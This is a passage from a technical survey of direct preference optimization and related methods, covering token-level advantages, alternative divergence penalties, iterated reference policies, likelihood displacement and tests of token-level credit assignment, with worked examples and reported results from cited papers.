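The second term is a forward KL divergence, which takes the two policies in the reverse of the usual order. In the tree, the two terms for a are 0.219 and 0.031, which add up to 0.25. For c after a, they are 0.380 and 0.120, which add up to 0.5. The total is 0.75, which equals the reward, 1, minus the reference policy's average reward, 0.25. Adding the forward divergences to DPO's log-ratios changes the optimal policy from the fixed point to the result of a single improvement step, while the labels and the link function stay the same.

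*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) aims for the same one-step policy but compares tokens individually, as ADPO does. It assumes a Bradley-Terry model in which the probability that the preferred answer's token t beats the rejected answer's token t depends on the difference in Q_ref. The two tokens follow different prefixes, so the normalizing factors Z(s) do not cancel, and ADPO's loss does not correct for this. *TokenRatio* adds a correction for each pair of prefixes, which a small extra network predicts. A second version replaces Q_ref with the advantage, and the correction becomes a difference between two forward KL divergences, estimated from the models' probabilities.

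Nguyen and colleagues prove that with enough model capacity and data that cover every case, the minimum of their loss is the one-step policy. The proof assumes that the labels follow the token-level preference model, which whole-answer labels generally do not. For "ac" against "bc", the Q_ref gaps are 0.5 at the first token and 1 at the second. Their sum is 1.5, but the judges see a reward gap of 1. The sum is too large because it counts the expected reward for a at the first token and again when it arrives. The advantage gaps are 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to the correct 1. Even with advantages, a single label for the pair does not show how often each token would have won on its own. Nguyen and colleagues call the method a surrogate derived from sequence-level preferences.

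Their first version averaged 70.4 on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks with Llama 3 8B, against 66.2 for DPO and 67.9 for TDPO. With Mistral 7B, it averaged 61.0, against 59.3 for DPO and 58.4 for TDPO. The second version came within 0.3 points of the first on both models, which fits their explanation that the two versions estimate the same correction. They did not compare their method with ADPO, so we can't tell how much the correction contributes.

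### Penalties other than KL

All the token-level scores so far contain a log-ratio because the penalty is a KL divergence. More generally, if the penalty Ω is convex and smooth and the best policy gives every token a positive probability, then moving a little probability from one token to another cannot improve the penalized score. Q(s,a) − Ω′(a) must therefore have the same value λ for all tokens, where Ω′(a) is the derivative of the penalty with respect to π(a|s).

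The value of the state is V(s) = ⟨π,Q⟩ − Ω(π), where ⟨π,Q⟩ is the average of Q under the policy. Replacing Q with Ω′ + λ gives V(s) = ⟨π,Ω′⟩ + λ − Ω(π). Subtracting this from Q removes λ:

Q(s,a) − V(s) = Ω′(a) − ⟨π,Ω′⟩ + Ω(π).

Jeon and colleagues use the right-hand side as a reward for imitation learning and prove that the expert's policy is the only optimal policy under this reward. Maximizing the penalized return is then equivalent to minimizing a sum of Bregman divergences from the expert. A Bregman divergence measures how far a convex function rises above its tangent. When the function is negative entropy, the divergence is the KL divergence.

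The familiar case is Ω(π) = β Σ_a π(a) ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)]. Its derivative with respect to π(a) is β ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)] + β, and the average of that derivative under π is Ω(π) + β. The Ω(π) and β terms cancel, leaving β times the log-ratio. With other penalties, the last two terms usually remain.

The advantages still telescope, so their sum over a completion is R(x,y) − V(x). Every smooth token-level penalty therefore has its own direct loss, as long as the optimal policy gives every token nonzero probability. We get this loss by replacing the log-ratio in DPO with the general expression. The only extra computation is an average over the vocabulary at each position, which is small because the model already computes those probabilities.

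We can check this in the two-token tree, using half the sum of squared probabilities as the penalty. The formula becomes Q − V = π(a) − ½ Σ π². The best policy chooses a with probability 0.875 and then always chooses c. The advantages of these two choices are 0.484 and 0.5, which add up to 0.984. V(x) is 0.016, so this sum equals 1 − V(x).

With this penalty, the method fails when a token's probability is zero, because the policy no longer determines how bad the token is. If the reward for "ac" were 10 instead of 1, the policy after a would be the same, because c already has a probability of 1. The formula would still assign −0.5 to d, when its true advantage is −9.5. A KL penalty avoids this because no finite reward can reduce a possible token's probability to exactly zero.

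### Penalties on whole answers

Several methods change the penalty at the level of the completion instead. Zeng and colleagues describe f-DPO as a version of DPO that allows different divergences in place of KL. Let u(y) = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and let the penalty be β times the average of f(u) over the reference policy's completions, for some convex function f. The condition for the best policy is

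R(x,y) = β f′(u(y)) + λ(x).

Both answers share a prompt, so λ(x) cancels and computing the loss requires only f′(u) for each answer. At the token level, the corresponding constant differs between states, so the general formula there has two more terms.

For KL, f′(u) is ln u plus a constant, and the logarithm splits into a sum over tokens. Other choices of f do not split this way, so the token and sequence problems have different solutions. For example, with the chi-squared penalty f(u) = ½(u − 1)² and β = 1 in the tree, applying the penalty to whole completions gives "ac" a probability of 0.438 and each of the others 0.188. Applying it at every token gives "ac" 0.492, "ad" 0.164, and "bc" and "bd" 0.172 each. When a model is trained with such a penalty at the sequence level, its loss has no per-token terms that we could read as token advantages.

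χPO adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, which replaces ln u with u + ln u in the loss. The logarithm dominates when u is small, so the method behaves like DPO there. For large u the linear term dominates, and an answer's probability grows roughly in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially. The added penalty is meant to keep the policy from putting too much probability on answers whose rewards the preference data hardly constrain.

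The difference is largest for rare answers. In the table's example, the reference policy gives one answer with a probability of one in a million, and all the other answers have equal rewards. The table shows what happens when the rare answer's reward is 10β higher than the others' and when it is 10β lower.

| Penalty | Probability if better | Share of its reference probability kept if worse |
|---|---|---|
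| KL (DPO) | 2.2% | 0.005% |
| Forward KL | 90% | 9% |
| KL plus chi-squared (χPO) | 0.0009% | 0.012% |

According to Zeng and colleagues, f-DPO's results show that forward KL covers the reference policy's whole range of answers, which increases diversity. The last column is consistent with this, since even a bad answer keeps 9% of its former probability. But forward KL hardly penalizes new behavior. If the policy gives 90% of the probability to an answer the reference almost never produces, the penalty is only β ln 10, because the other answers all remain possible. If that answer's high reward is an error in the labels, forward KL is the worst of the three choices.

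### Refreshing the reference policy

Developers often run preference training in rounds and use the model from one round as the reference policy for the next. In the terms of this analysis, they apply the policy operator T_R repeatedly. If the reward stays the same and each round reaches its exact optimum, the exponents add up, and after k rounds the policy is

π_k(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(kR(x,y)/β) / Z_k(x).

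After k rounds, the policy is the one that a single round would have produced with a penalty of β/k. In the prime-number example with β = 1, ten rounds raise the probability of "No" from 0.2 to 0.9998. As the number of rounds grows, the policy approaches one that produces only the highest-reward completions, because the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not its total departure from the original model.

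With the discounted and length-averaged losses, k rounds are also equivalent to dividing β by k. Both losses are linear in the log-ratios, so the log-ratios of successive rounds add up.

The rule fails for χPO, but refreshing the reference still defeats χPO's purpose. One round multiplies the probability of the rare, high-reward answer in the table by about 9, and the next round starts from that higher probability and multiplies it again. After seven exact rounds, the policy gives the answer more than 99.9% of the time, a level it reaches in three rounds with an ordinary KL penalty.

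Refreshing has one advantage when the rewards are noisy. If round j fits its own estimate R_j, the final exponent is the sum of the estimates divided by β, or k/β times their average. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard et al., 2020) analyzes the corresponding effect in general reinforcement learning. When an algorithm penalizes each new policy for departing from the previous one, its policy depends on the average of all its Q-value estimates so far, so independent errors partly cancel.

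In preference training, suppose the true reward gap between two answers is 1 and each round's estimate of it has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. A single round ranks the pair wrongly 31% of the time. After 16 rounds, the summed estimate has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 8, so the ranking is wrong only 2% of the time. This improvement requires the errors to be independent across rounds. If the same judge labels every round and always favors longer answers, summing 16 rounds multiplies that bias by 16, just as it does the true reward gap.

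## Checking whether training reaches the predicted policy

The policies derived so far minimize a loss over all possible policies, usually with unlimited labels. In practice, developers train one particular network on a finite dataset for a limited number of steps. The result is π_R, the best penalized policy for the judges' reward, only under these conditions:

| Condition | Failure | Symptom | Check |
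|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: comparisons connect all the completions the model might produce | Probability moves to text that nobody compared | Preferred and rejected completions both become less likely | Have judges compare the trained model's samples with answers from the dataset |
| Preference model: labels follow the assumed link function | The loss fits reward gaps of the wrong size | Fitted preference probabilities differ from the judges' actual votes | Collect several labels for some pairs and compare the vote shares |
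| Capacity: the network can represent π_R | The result depends on how often each kind of pair occurs | Some kinds of pairs stay misranked however long training lasts | Retrain with different pair frequencies |
| Enough data and training | The policy fits noise or stops short of the minimum | New pairs fit worse than training pairs, or the loss is still falling | Repeat with half the data and with more steps |

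If the reward is known, as in a synthetic experiment, we can check all four conditions with one test. At the optimum, β times a completion's log-ratio equals R(x,y) − V(x). We can therefore take many completions of one prompt, including some that were not in the training data, and plot their scaled log-ratios against their rewards. The points should lie on a line with slope 1. Any other pattern means the policy isn't π_R, although we can't identify the cause from the plot alone.

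### Completions that no pair contains

Suppose a prompt has three possible completions, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The data compare only A and B, and judges prefer A 80% of the time. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the log-ratio of A exceeds that of B by ln 4, or 1.386. Since A and B start out equally likely, this means that A must be four times as likely as B. Many policies meet this requirement:

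| Policy | A | B | C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 |
| Trained, first possibility | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.500 |
| Trained, second possibility | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.500 |

In the last row, the loss has reached its minimum even though both compared completions have become less likely. This policy is optimal for a reward that scores C 2.0 higher than A, although no judge saw C. Comparing C with either A or B would determine how C's reward compares with A's. The loss determines the relative probabilities of two completions only if a chain of comparisons connects them.

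*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly notes that the loss has no explicit gradient that raises the probability of a high-reward answer missing from the comparisons. Training on other answers may still make it more likely as a side effect, because all completions share the network's parameters.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show that the DPO loss also follows from a much less sensible objective. Suppose the penalty covers only the set S of completions in the dataset, so that moving probability to any other text costs nothing:

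E_π[R(y)] − β Σ_{y in S} π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

Let R_max be the highest reward of any completion outside S, and suppose that no completion in S exceeds it. Setting the derivatives equal gives, for every completion in S,

ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = (R(y) − R_max)/β − 1.

The difference between two such log-ratios is the same as in the ordinary solution, so substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives the same DPO loss. But every completion in the dataset keeps at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability. If C is as good as A in the example, A falls to 0.147, B falls to 0.037 and C rises to 0.816. The loss therefore doesn't favor the ordinary solution over such a policy, but this doesn't show that training ends up at one.

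Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO, which replaces ln u in the loss with (ln u)/u, where u is π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Its penalty is lowest at u = 1, whereas the KL penalty is lowest at u = 1/e. This removes the forced drop to 37% of the reference probability, but a completion in the dataset still loses probability under the partial penalty if some unseen completion has a higher reward.

In reported experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries, SquaredPO reduced the fall in likelihood and performed competitively with DPO. This may be partly because the policy moves less. A rejected completion whose log-ratio falls to −3 contributes −3β to the DPO margin but about −60β to the SquaredPO margin, so the SquaredPO loss flattens much sooner.

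Covering the good answers can take an enormous dataset. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes earlier worst-case results in which the number of samples needed is roughly the ratio between an answer's probability under the best policy and its probability under the initial policy. This ratio grows exponentially as β falls. If the best policy usually gives an answer that the initial policy produces once in a million attempts, about a million samples are needed to see it once. If another model wrote the answers in the dataset, that model's probabilities replace the initial policy's in the ratio.

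### Labels that don't follow the assumed model

Good coverage isn't enough if the labels don't reflect the size of the reward gaps. Clavier and colleagues tested this on a three-armed bandit with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1 and a uniform reference policy. They built 10,000 pairs by sampling arms from two distributions, one with probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and the other with (0.05, 0.05, 0.9). The arm with the higher reward always won.

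At β = 1, the best policy chooses the arms 55%, 33% and 12% of the time. In the experiment, ShiQ and CoPG, which train on the rewards themselves, converged to this policy, while DPO converged to a biased one. Clavier and colleagues attribute the bias to the labels, which do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Labels like these give only the order of the rewards, so no method could recover the best policy from them alone.

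Because the labels are unanimous, the DPO loss has no finite minimum, and a long enough run puts nearly all the probability on the first arm. Early in training, plain gradient descent on the three logits can instead favor the second-best arm, because that arm has more wins net of losses. If each pair takes one arm from each distribution, the second arm beats the third in 21.5% of pairs, the first beats the third in 12.5%, and the first beats the second in 1.5%. Subtracting losses from wins gives the second arm a net 20% and the first 14%. Neither the early nor the late policy is close to 55–33–12.

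If judges had followed the Bradley-Terry model, they would have preferred the first arm to the second 62% of the time. About 150 of the same pairs compare the two best arms directly, and they would have given an estimate of the true reward gap of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.17. Including comparisons with the third arm would have reduced the error to about 0.08, but only because the model assumes that reward gaps add up.

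This experiment doesn't compare the methods fairly, because ShiQ and CoPG received the numerical rewards. But it suggests that, as a precaution, developers whose labels come from a reward model can draw each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability instead of always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. Developers who use human judges can collect several votes on some pairs and compare them with the fitted gap. If the gap is 2, for example, about 88% of the votes should go to the higher-ranked answer.

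### Policies that the network can't represent

The derivation of DPO also assumes that the network can produce any probability distribution over completions. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study networks that can't. Each setting of the network's weights defines an implicit reward, so a network that can't produce every distribution can express only some rewards. With unlimited Bradley-Terry labels, DPO selects the one that minimizes the same frequency-weighted KL divergence that it minimizes when no reward fits every pair.

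If the true reward is in the set, one reward fits every pair exactly, so the pair frequencies don't matter. Otherwise, minimizing the loss means accepting larger errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and the most common pairs get the most weight.

Their example has three completions with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, which we can call best, middle and worst. The policy has one adjustable number θ and gives the completions probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so all three are equally likely. Raising the middle completion relative to the worst one requires a positive θ, which lowers the best completion. With β = 1, the frequencies of the pairs decide the result:

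| Pairs in the data | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| Only middle against worst | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 1.85 |
| All pairs equally common | 0.481 | 0.205 | 0.314 | 2.17 |
| Only best against middle | 0.507 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 2.20 |
| Best penalized policy in this family | 0.664 | 0.091 | 0.245 | 2.42 |

In the second row, DPO makes the policy worse than the reference, even though the labels are accurate and training has reached the minimum of the loss. The result is nearly the same if the data contain a few of the other pairs. Gopalan and colleagues point out that poor coverage does not cause this, since the reference policy gives every completion a probability of one third. A two-stage method that first learned the correct reward and then searched the same family of policies would reach the policy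 in the last row.

Their correction, AuxDPO, adds a free number δ(x,y) to each completion's implicit reward during training. A penalty keeps these numbers from changing which small step away from the reference policy is best. In the example, the penalty forces the best and middle completions to have the same δ. The loss can then fit the true rewards exactly, with a δ of 2.5 for the best and middle completions, a δ of 1 for the worst, and βθ = −0.5. Because every pair fits, how often each pair appears no longer matters.

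This correction relies on an approximation for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference. At β = 10, it gives θ = −0.050, while the best value is −0.053. At β = 1, it gives −0.5, while the best value is −0.995, so the policy moves in the right direction but only about half as far as it should.

In one experiment, Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data from UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. They also tested a version trained on part of MMLU-Pro. The original model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly. The comparison also included DPOP, a method that adds a term penalizing drops in the preferred answer's likelihood below its reference value.

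| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

These are large improvements over DPO, but they don't establish that limited capacity was the problem. AuxDPO adds two free numbers for every training pair, and these could also absorb labeling errors or keep the model from fitting individual pairs too closely. A language model usually has far more parameters than the dataset has pairs, so it can often fit every observed preference. Limited capacity should matter more when many prompts depend on the same few directions in parameter space, or when developers train only a small part of the network. Changing the pair frequencies while keeping the labels fixed would test the capacity explanation more directly.

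### DPO against a separate reward model

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with two-stage RLHF when either model has limited capacity. They assume unlimited data and exact optimization at each stage:

| What the models can represent | Result |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | Both methods find the best policy |
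| The true reward, but not the best policy | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, and sometimes better |
| The best policy, but not the true reward | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| Neither | The result depends on the rewards that each method learns |

In the last case, the two methods perform equally well if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards. Online DPO, which collects new pairs as the policy changes, can then outperform both. But when only the policy's capacity is limited, Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can remain worse than RLHF, even with a sampling method designed to follow the true objective.

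With finite data, a separate reward model can have an advantage over DPO even if neither model is limited. In one construction, the reward depends on only k of d features, and the data contain n preference pairs. DPO's estimation error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward model restricted to k features has an error of about k ln(d)/n, ignoring constants and smaller factors. With 1,000 features, 5 of them relevant, and 10,000 pairs, these expressions are 0.1 and 0.0035. A more common estimator, which penalizes the total size of the coefficients, has an upper bound on its error proportional to the square root of the second expression, or 0.059.

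Shi and colleagues explain that DPO can distort a reward's simple structure. A token's log-ratio includes a change in value, which combines the rewards of all possible continuations, so a reward that depends on few features can require a policy that depends on many. The size of the advantage is specific to this construction, and real rewards may be less sparse.

RLHF can also fail at policy optimization, which this comparison assumes succeeds. A practical check is to train a reward model on the same pairs and compare its accuracy on new pairs with that of the policy's log-ratios. If the reward model ranks new pairs much better, the preference data contain information that DPO has failed to use.

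### Why preferred completions become less likely

A fall in the likelihood of preferred completions is the most common warning sign, and researchers have explained it in several ways. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to fine-tuning on the preferred completions before DPO, based on an identity that holds for any policy π:

E_ref[ ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ] = −KL(π_ref, π).

Without that fine-tuning, the identity doesn't imply that the preferred completions fall. If both completions in each pair come from the reference policy, the preferred ones can rise as long as the rejected ones fall by more.

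The 2024 experiments fit this account. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, the average log-ratio showed little trend, and the log-ratio for preferred completions stayed above zero. The identity explains why some decline is expected even at the optimum, but it doesn't predict which completions will gain the lost probability.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the decline to "likelihood underdetermination". Adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of both completions leaves the DPO loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't resist a shared fall. They rewrite the average loss, apart from a constant, as

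−β E[s(y) ln π(y)] + ½ E[KL(½, σ(z))].

Here s(y) is a completion's average win rate minus one half, and z is β times the difference between the log-ratios of two completions. KL(½, σ(z)) is the KL divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability σ(z). This second term doesn't use preference labels, so it could also be computed on completions that no judge has seen. Ordinary DPO computes it only for labeled pairs, which leaves the other completions unconstrained.

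Their method, PRO, computes the second term over a larger set. It treats all unlabeled completions as one combined completion, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labeled ones. For pairwise data, this can amount to adding artificial ties between the combined completion and each labeled one. If all three pairs are equally common in the earlier example, PRO gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.57, 0.25 and 0.19. The preferred completion becomes more likely, as intended, but the ties also weaken the real preference, lowering the fitted probability that A beats B from 80% to 70%.

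Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on helpfulness and harmlessness data. With DPO at β = 0.1, answers got much longer and the win rate fell as training continued, while PRO kept both nearly constant. But with KTO, which scores answers separately instead of contrasting pairs, the average length also rose from 114 to 236 and the win rate fell by 6.6 points. Underdetermination therefore can't be the only cause of longer answers and lower win rates.

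Neither the identity nor the free constant explains why probability moves to one unseen answer instead of another. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, study this under the name "likelihood displacement". They trained models on one prompt at a time, with a preferred and a rejected answer of one token each. These are three of their results, averaged over ten prompts:

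| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained included |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The second number is the lowest value during training. Some of the probability went to harmless variants of the preferred word, such as the same word with a space in front. The decline also happened in models without initial fine-tuning, so the explanation based on the reference policy isn't sufficient here.

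The cause lies in how a network computes its logits. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden state, and each possible next token as another list, its embedding. A token's logit is the inner product of its embedding and the hidden state. A DPO update moves the hidden state toward the preferred token's embedding and away from the rejected token's. When those embeddings are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the update may raise a third token's logit more than the preferred token's.

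A one-dimensional example shows this. Let the embeddings be 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", with initial probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Training on the preference for "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state in the positive direction, since −1 − (−2) = 1. A move of 1 changes the three logits by 1, −1 and −2. The probability of "No" then drops from 0.6 to 0.41 and that of "Never" from 0.3 to 0.08, while "Yes" rises from 0.1 to 0.51. The log-ratio gap between "No" and "Never" grows by 1, so the loss at β = 1 falls from 0.693 to 0.313.

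For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states over each answer. Their CHES score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared norm of the preferred answer's sum. Developers can compute this score before training. Pairs with high scores are likely to lower the preferred answer's probability. In one test, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the decline and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers.

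Gradients can also concentrate probability on answers that are already likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) summarizes Ren and Sutherland's explanation of this "squeezing effect". When an update lowers a rejected token's log-probability, it raises each other token's logit in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely of these tokens gains the most. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this pattern in Pythia-410M, along with an especially severe decline in the probability of responses that were already improbable.

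### Keeping the pair's total probability constant

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, try to prevent displacement with an extra penalty. They reason that the DPO loss omits the partition function, so training has no incentive to keep it at the correct value. In their illustration, completions A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the only label prefers B to A. If A and B both fall, C gains probability without any evidence in its favor. They therefore penalize changes in the pair's combined likelihood:

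λ ( ln[ (m(y⁺) + m(y⁻)) / (m_ref(y⁺) + m_ref(y⁻)) ] )².

Here m(y) is the geometric mean of the completion's token probabilities under the trained policy, m_ref(y) is the same quantity under the reference policy, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Adding the penalty to DPO with length averaging gives N-DPO, and adding it to SimPO gives N-SimPO.

The penalty adds an assumption about unseen text. It isn't needed to normalize the policy because, as Im and colleagues note, a language model's probabilities always add to one. For completions of one token, keeping the pair's total probability constant also keeps the total for all other completions constant. In the earlier example, C would stay at 0.2, which is optimal only if its reward equals V(x). Leaving it there is a cautious default when nobody has judged C, but the preference data don't imply it.

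For longer completions, the penalty doesn't keep the total probability constant. Suppose two 100-token completions both have a geometric mean token probability of 0.5, and training changes these means to 0.6 and 0.4. The means still sum to 1, so the penalty is zero, but the pair's total probability has grown by a factor of about 40 million. The penalty is better understood as a limit on how far the average token likelihood can drift.

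Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | DPO | N-DPO | SimPO | N-SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.7% | 25.5% | 26.3% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 25.5% |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 9.0% | 9.9% | 5.2% | 8.7% |

N-DPO outperformed DPO on all three models. On seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, it also raised the Llama model's average by 3.0 points from its starting level, while DPO lowered it by 3.3. N-SimPO had mixed results. It improved OLMo's win rate but lowered the model's benchmark average by 4.8 points, while SimPO lowered it by 0.7.

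They also found that a few tokens account for much of the fall in likelihood. In the Llama model trained with DPO, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each answer was typically around −10. One such token alone makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely. N-DPO mainly moved these extreme values closer to zero. Developers should therefore check the distribution of token log-ratios before taking a low total to mean that the model has moved away from the whole answer.

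### When a lower likelihood is harmful

Adding a supervised loss on the preferred completions is the simplest way to keep their likelihood high. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* used such a term with length-averaged DPO and found little decline in likelihood, but it didn't include a comparison run without the term. A high likelihood also doesn't guarantee good answers. When Im and colleagues added a supervised loss to DPO, the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 4.1%, down from 18.8% before any preference training.

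Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied the relationship more systematically by training models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. They repeatedly measured the models' performance against GPT-3.5-Turbo, using a reward model as the judge. Neither a higher likelihood for preferred completions nor a larger gap between preferred and rejected ones reliably improved performance. A curve fitted the results about 25% better than a straight line. A higher likelihood was associated with better recall of facts, and a slightly lower one with more varied output and better performance on new prompts.

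They propose two measurements to help distinguish useful variety from damage. The first is the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when their probabilities are similar. As preferred completions become less likely, this entropy may rise at first because other reasonable tokens are becoming nearly as probable as the preferred ones. If it then falls, those other tokens are probably displacing the preferred ones. The second is the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. When that total shrinks, the model samples unlikely tokens more often and may, for example, switch languages mid-answer. In their experiments, both changes were reliable signs of declining performance. Developers can measure them during training without collecting new preference labels.

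## Testing whether the token scores carry information

A model can rank whole answers correctly and still give its highest scores to the wrong tokens. The DPO loss uses only the total log-ratio of each answer, so how this total is split among tokens depends on which answers are paired in the training data.

The two-token tree shows when the data determine this division. As before, β = 1, the reference policy gives every option a probability of 0.5, and "ac" has a reward of 1 while the other completions have 0. Suppose the data compare only "ac" with "bd". The loss is lowest when their total log-ratios differ by 1. One policy creates this whole gap at the first token, by choosing a 73.1% of the time and keeping the reference probabilities for the second token. Another creates it at the second token, by keeping the reference probabilities for the first and then choosing c 73.1% of the time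 after either a or b.

Adding comparisons of "ac" with "ad" and of "bc" with "bd" rules out both policies and leaves only the optimal one, which chooses a 65.0% of the time and then c 73.1% of the time. Pairs that share a beginning and then diverge therefore provide the information about single tokens. When a dataset has one pair per prompt and the two answers diverge within the first few words, how the score is divided among tokens depends mostly on how the network generalizes from other prompts, and only experiments can show whether it generalizes well.

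### An altered summary

In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues examined token scores in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model they had trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, the writer had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars and received an offer of 38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers altered a correct summary of the post, changing the offer to 250,000 and the job to a management position. The log-ratios stood out at these two errors and changed little elsewhere. The second error stood out even though it came after the first. The paper gives similar examples with an invented "busted knee" and an irrelevant "iPhone".

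These are a few selected cases, with no count of how often the method works. They also don't rule out a simpler explanation, that DPO only sharpened the reference policy, making likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less so. If so, every surprising token would get a low log-ratio, whether or not it was wrong, including the salary of 250,000. A better test would also insert words that are correct but unusual, and errors that sound plausible, such as an offer of 45,000.

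### Searching for likely answers

Rafailov and colleagues also used the token-level theory to explain why searching for likely text can improve a DPO model's answers. Value-guided search looks for the next K tokens that maximize their rewards, plus β times their reference log-probabilities, plus the value of the state they lead to:

Σ_{t=1..K} [ r(s_t,a_t) + β ln π_ref(a_t|s_t) ] + V(s_{K+1}).

At the exact optimum, r(s_t,a_t) = β ln[π\*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] + V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}). After substitution, the reference terms cancel and so do the intermediate values. This leaves

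V(s₁) + β Σ_{t=1..K} ln π\*(a_t|s_t).

V(s₁) is the same for every continuation, so the search gives the same result as searching for the most likely text under the optimal policy. In the tree, a scores −0.07 and b scores −0.69 by either formula.

To test whether the token scores carry information, Rafailov and colleagues used beam search, which extends several partial answers in parallel and keeps the most likely ones. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the human-preferred ones for 256 held-out posts. At three values of β, five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over the ordinary policy. With more beams, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favor longer text. The researchers attribute the decline to over-optimizing an imperfect learned reward.

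This result is useful for generating text but is weak evidence about the token scores. The derivation works for any policy and a reward that makes it optimal, even if that reward has nothing to do with quality. Part of the gain may come from avoiding unlikely tokens, since the ordinary policy sampled at temperature 1 from the 50 most likely tokens. Running the same search on the reference model would show how large that part is.

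A likelihood search maximizes a probability that depends on the reference policy as well as the reward. For "Is 9 a prime number?" with β = 1, the optimal policy answers "Yes" 60% of the time, so the search returns "Yes" even though "No" has the higher reward.

The long outputs may have another cause besides over-optimization. In one example with 20 beams, the model finished its summary and then copied the original post. Each extra token lowers the total log-probability, so beam search could select this text only if the model gave ending the summary a very low probability or the software ranked answers by average log-probability. Similarly, two beams helped a model trained with PPO, but more beams lowered its win rate and lengthened its summaries.

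### When the position of a reward is known

Clavier and colleagues compared whole-trajectory feedback with step-by-step rewards in a 5-by-5 grid, where an agent moves one square at a time from a fixed start to a goal in the corner. In one version, reaching the goal earns 7. In the other, the goal earns 3 and a treasure on the way earns 4. The researchers generated good trajectories with the optimal policy and bad ones with random moves, then trained DPO and CoPG on pairs containing one of each. They trained ShiQ on the same trajectories, unpaired, with the reward for each step.

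All the methods reached the goal in the first version. In the second, only ShiQ consistently collected the treasure as well. It first learned to reach the goal and later learned to collect the treasure.

Clavier and colleagues attribute the failure of DPO and CoPG to their reliance on terminal rewards. But DPO's preferred trajectories came from the optimal policy, which presumably collects the treasure, so the pairs did contain some information about the treasure. However, random trajectories go wrong in many ways, so DPO could tell the two groups apart without giving the treasure much credit. A fairer test of whether DPO can assign credit would have used pairs in which both trajectories reach the goal but only one collects the treasure.

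ShiQ outperformed DPO and CoPG on the tool-calling benchmark BFCL-V3, but a simplified version with one loss term per turn did as well as the full version with one term per token. The benefit therefore seems to come from identifying which turn earned the reward, and these results do not show that scores for single tokens added anything.

### Which tokens score highest changes during training

The log-ratios also depend on when in training we measure them. Zhao and colleagues tracked them through a DPO run and ranked tokens by absolute log-ratio. The top 20% early in training and the top 20% at the end overlapped by 56%. Two random selections of that size would overlap by 20%, so the early ranking already contains some lasting signal, but almost half of the top tokens change.

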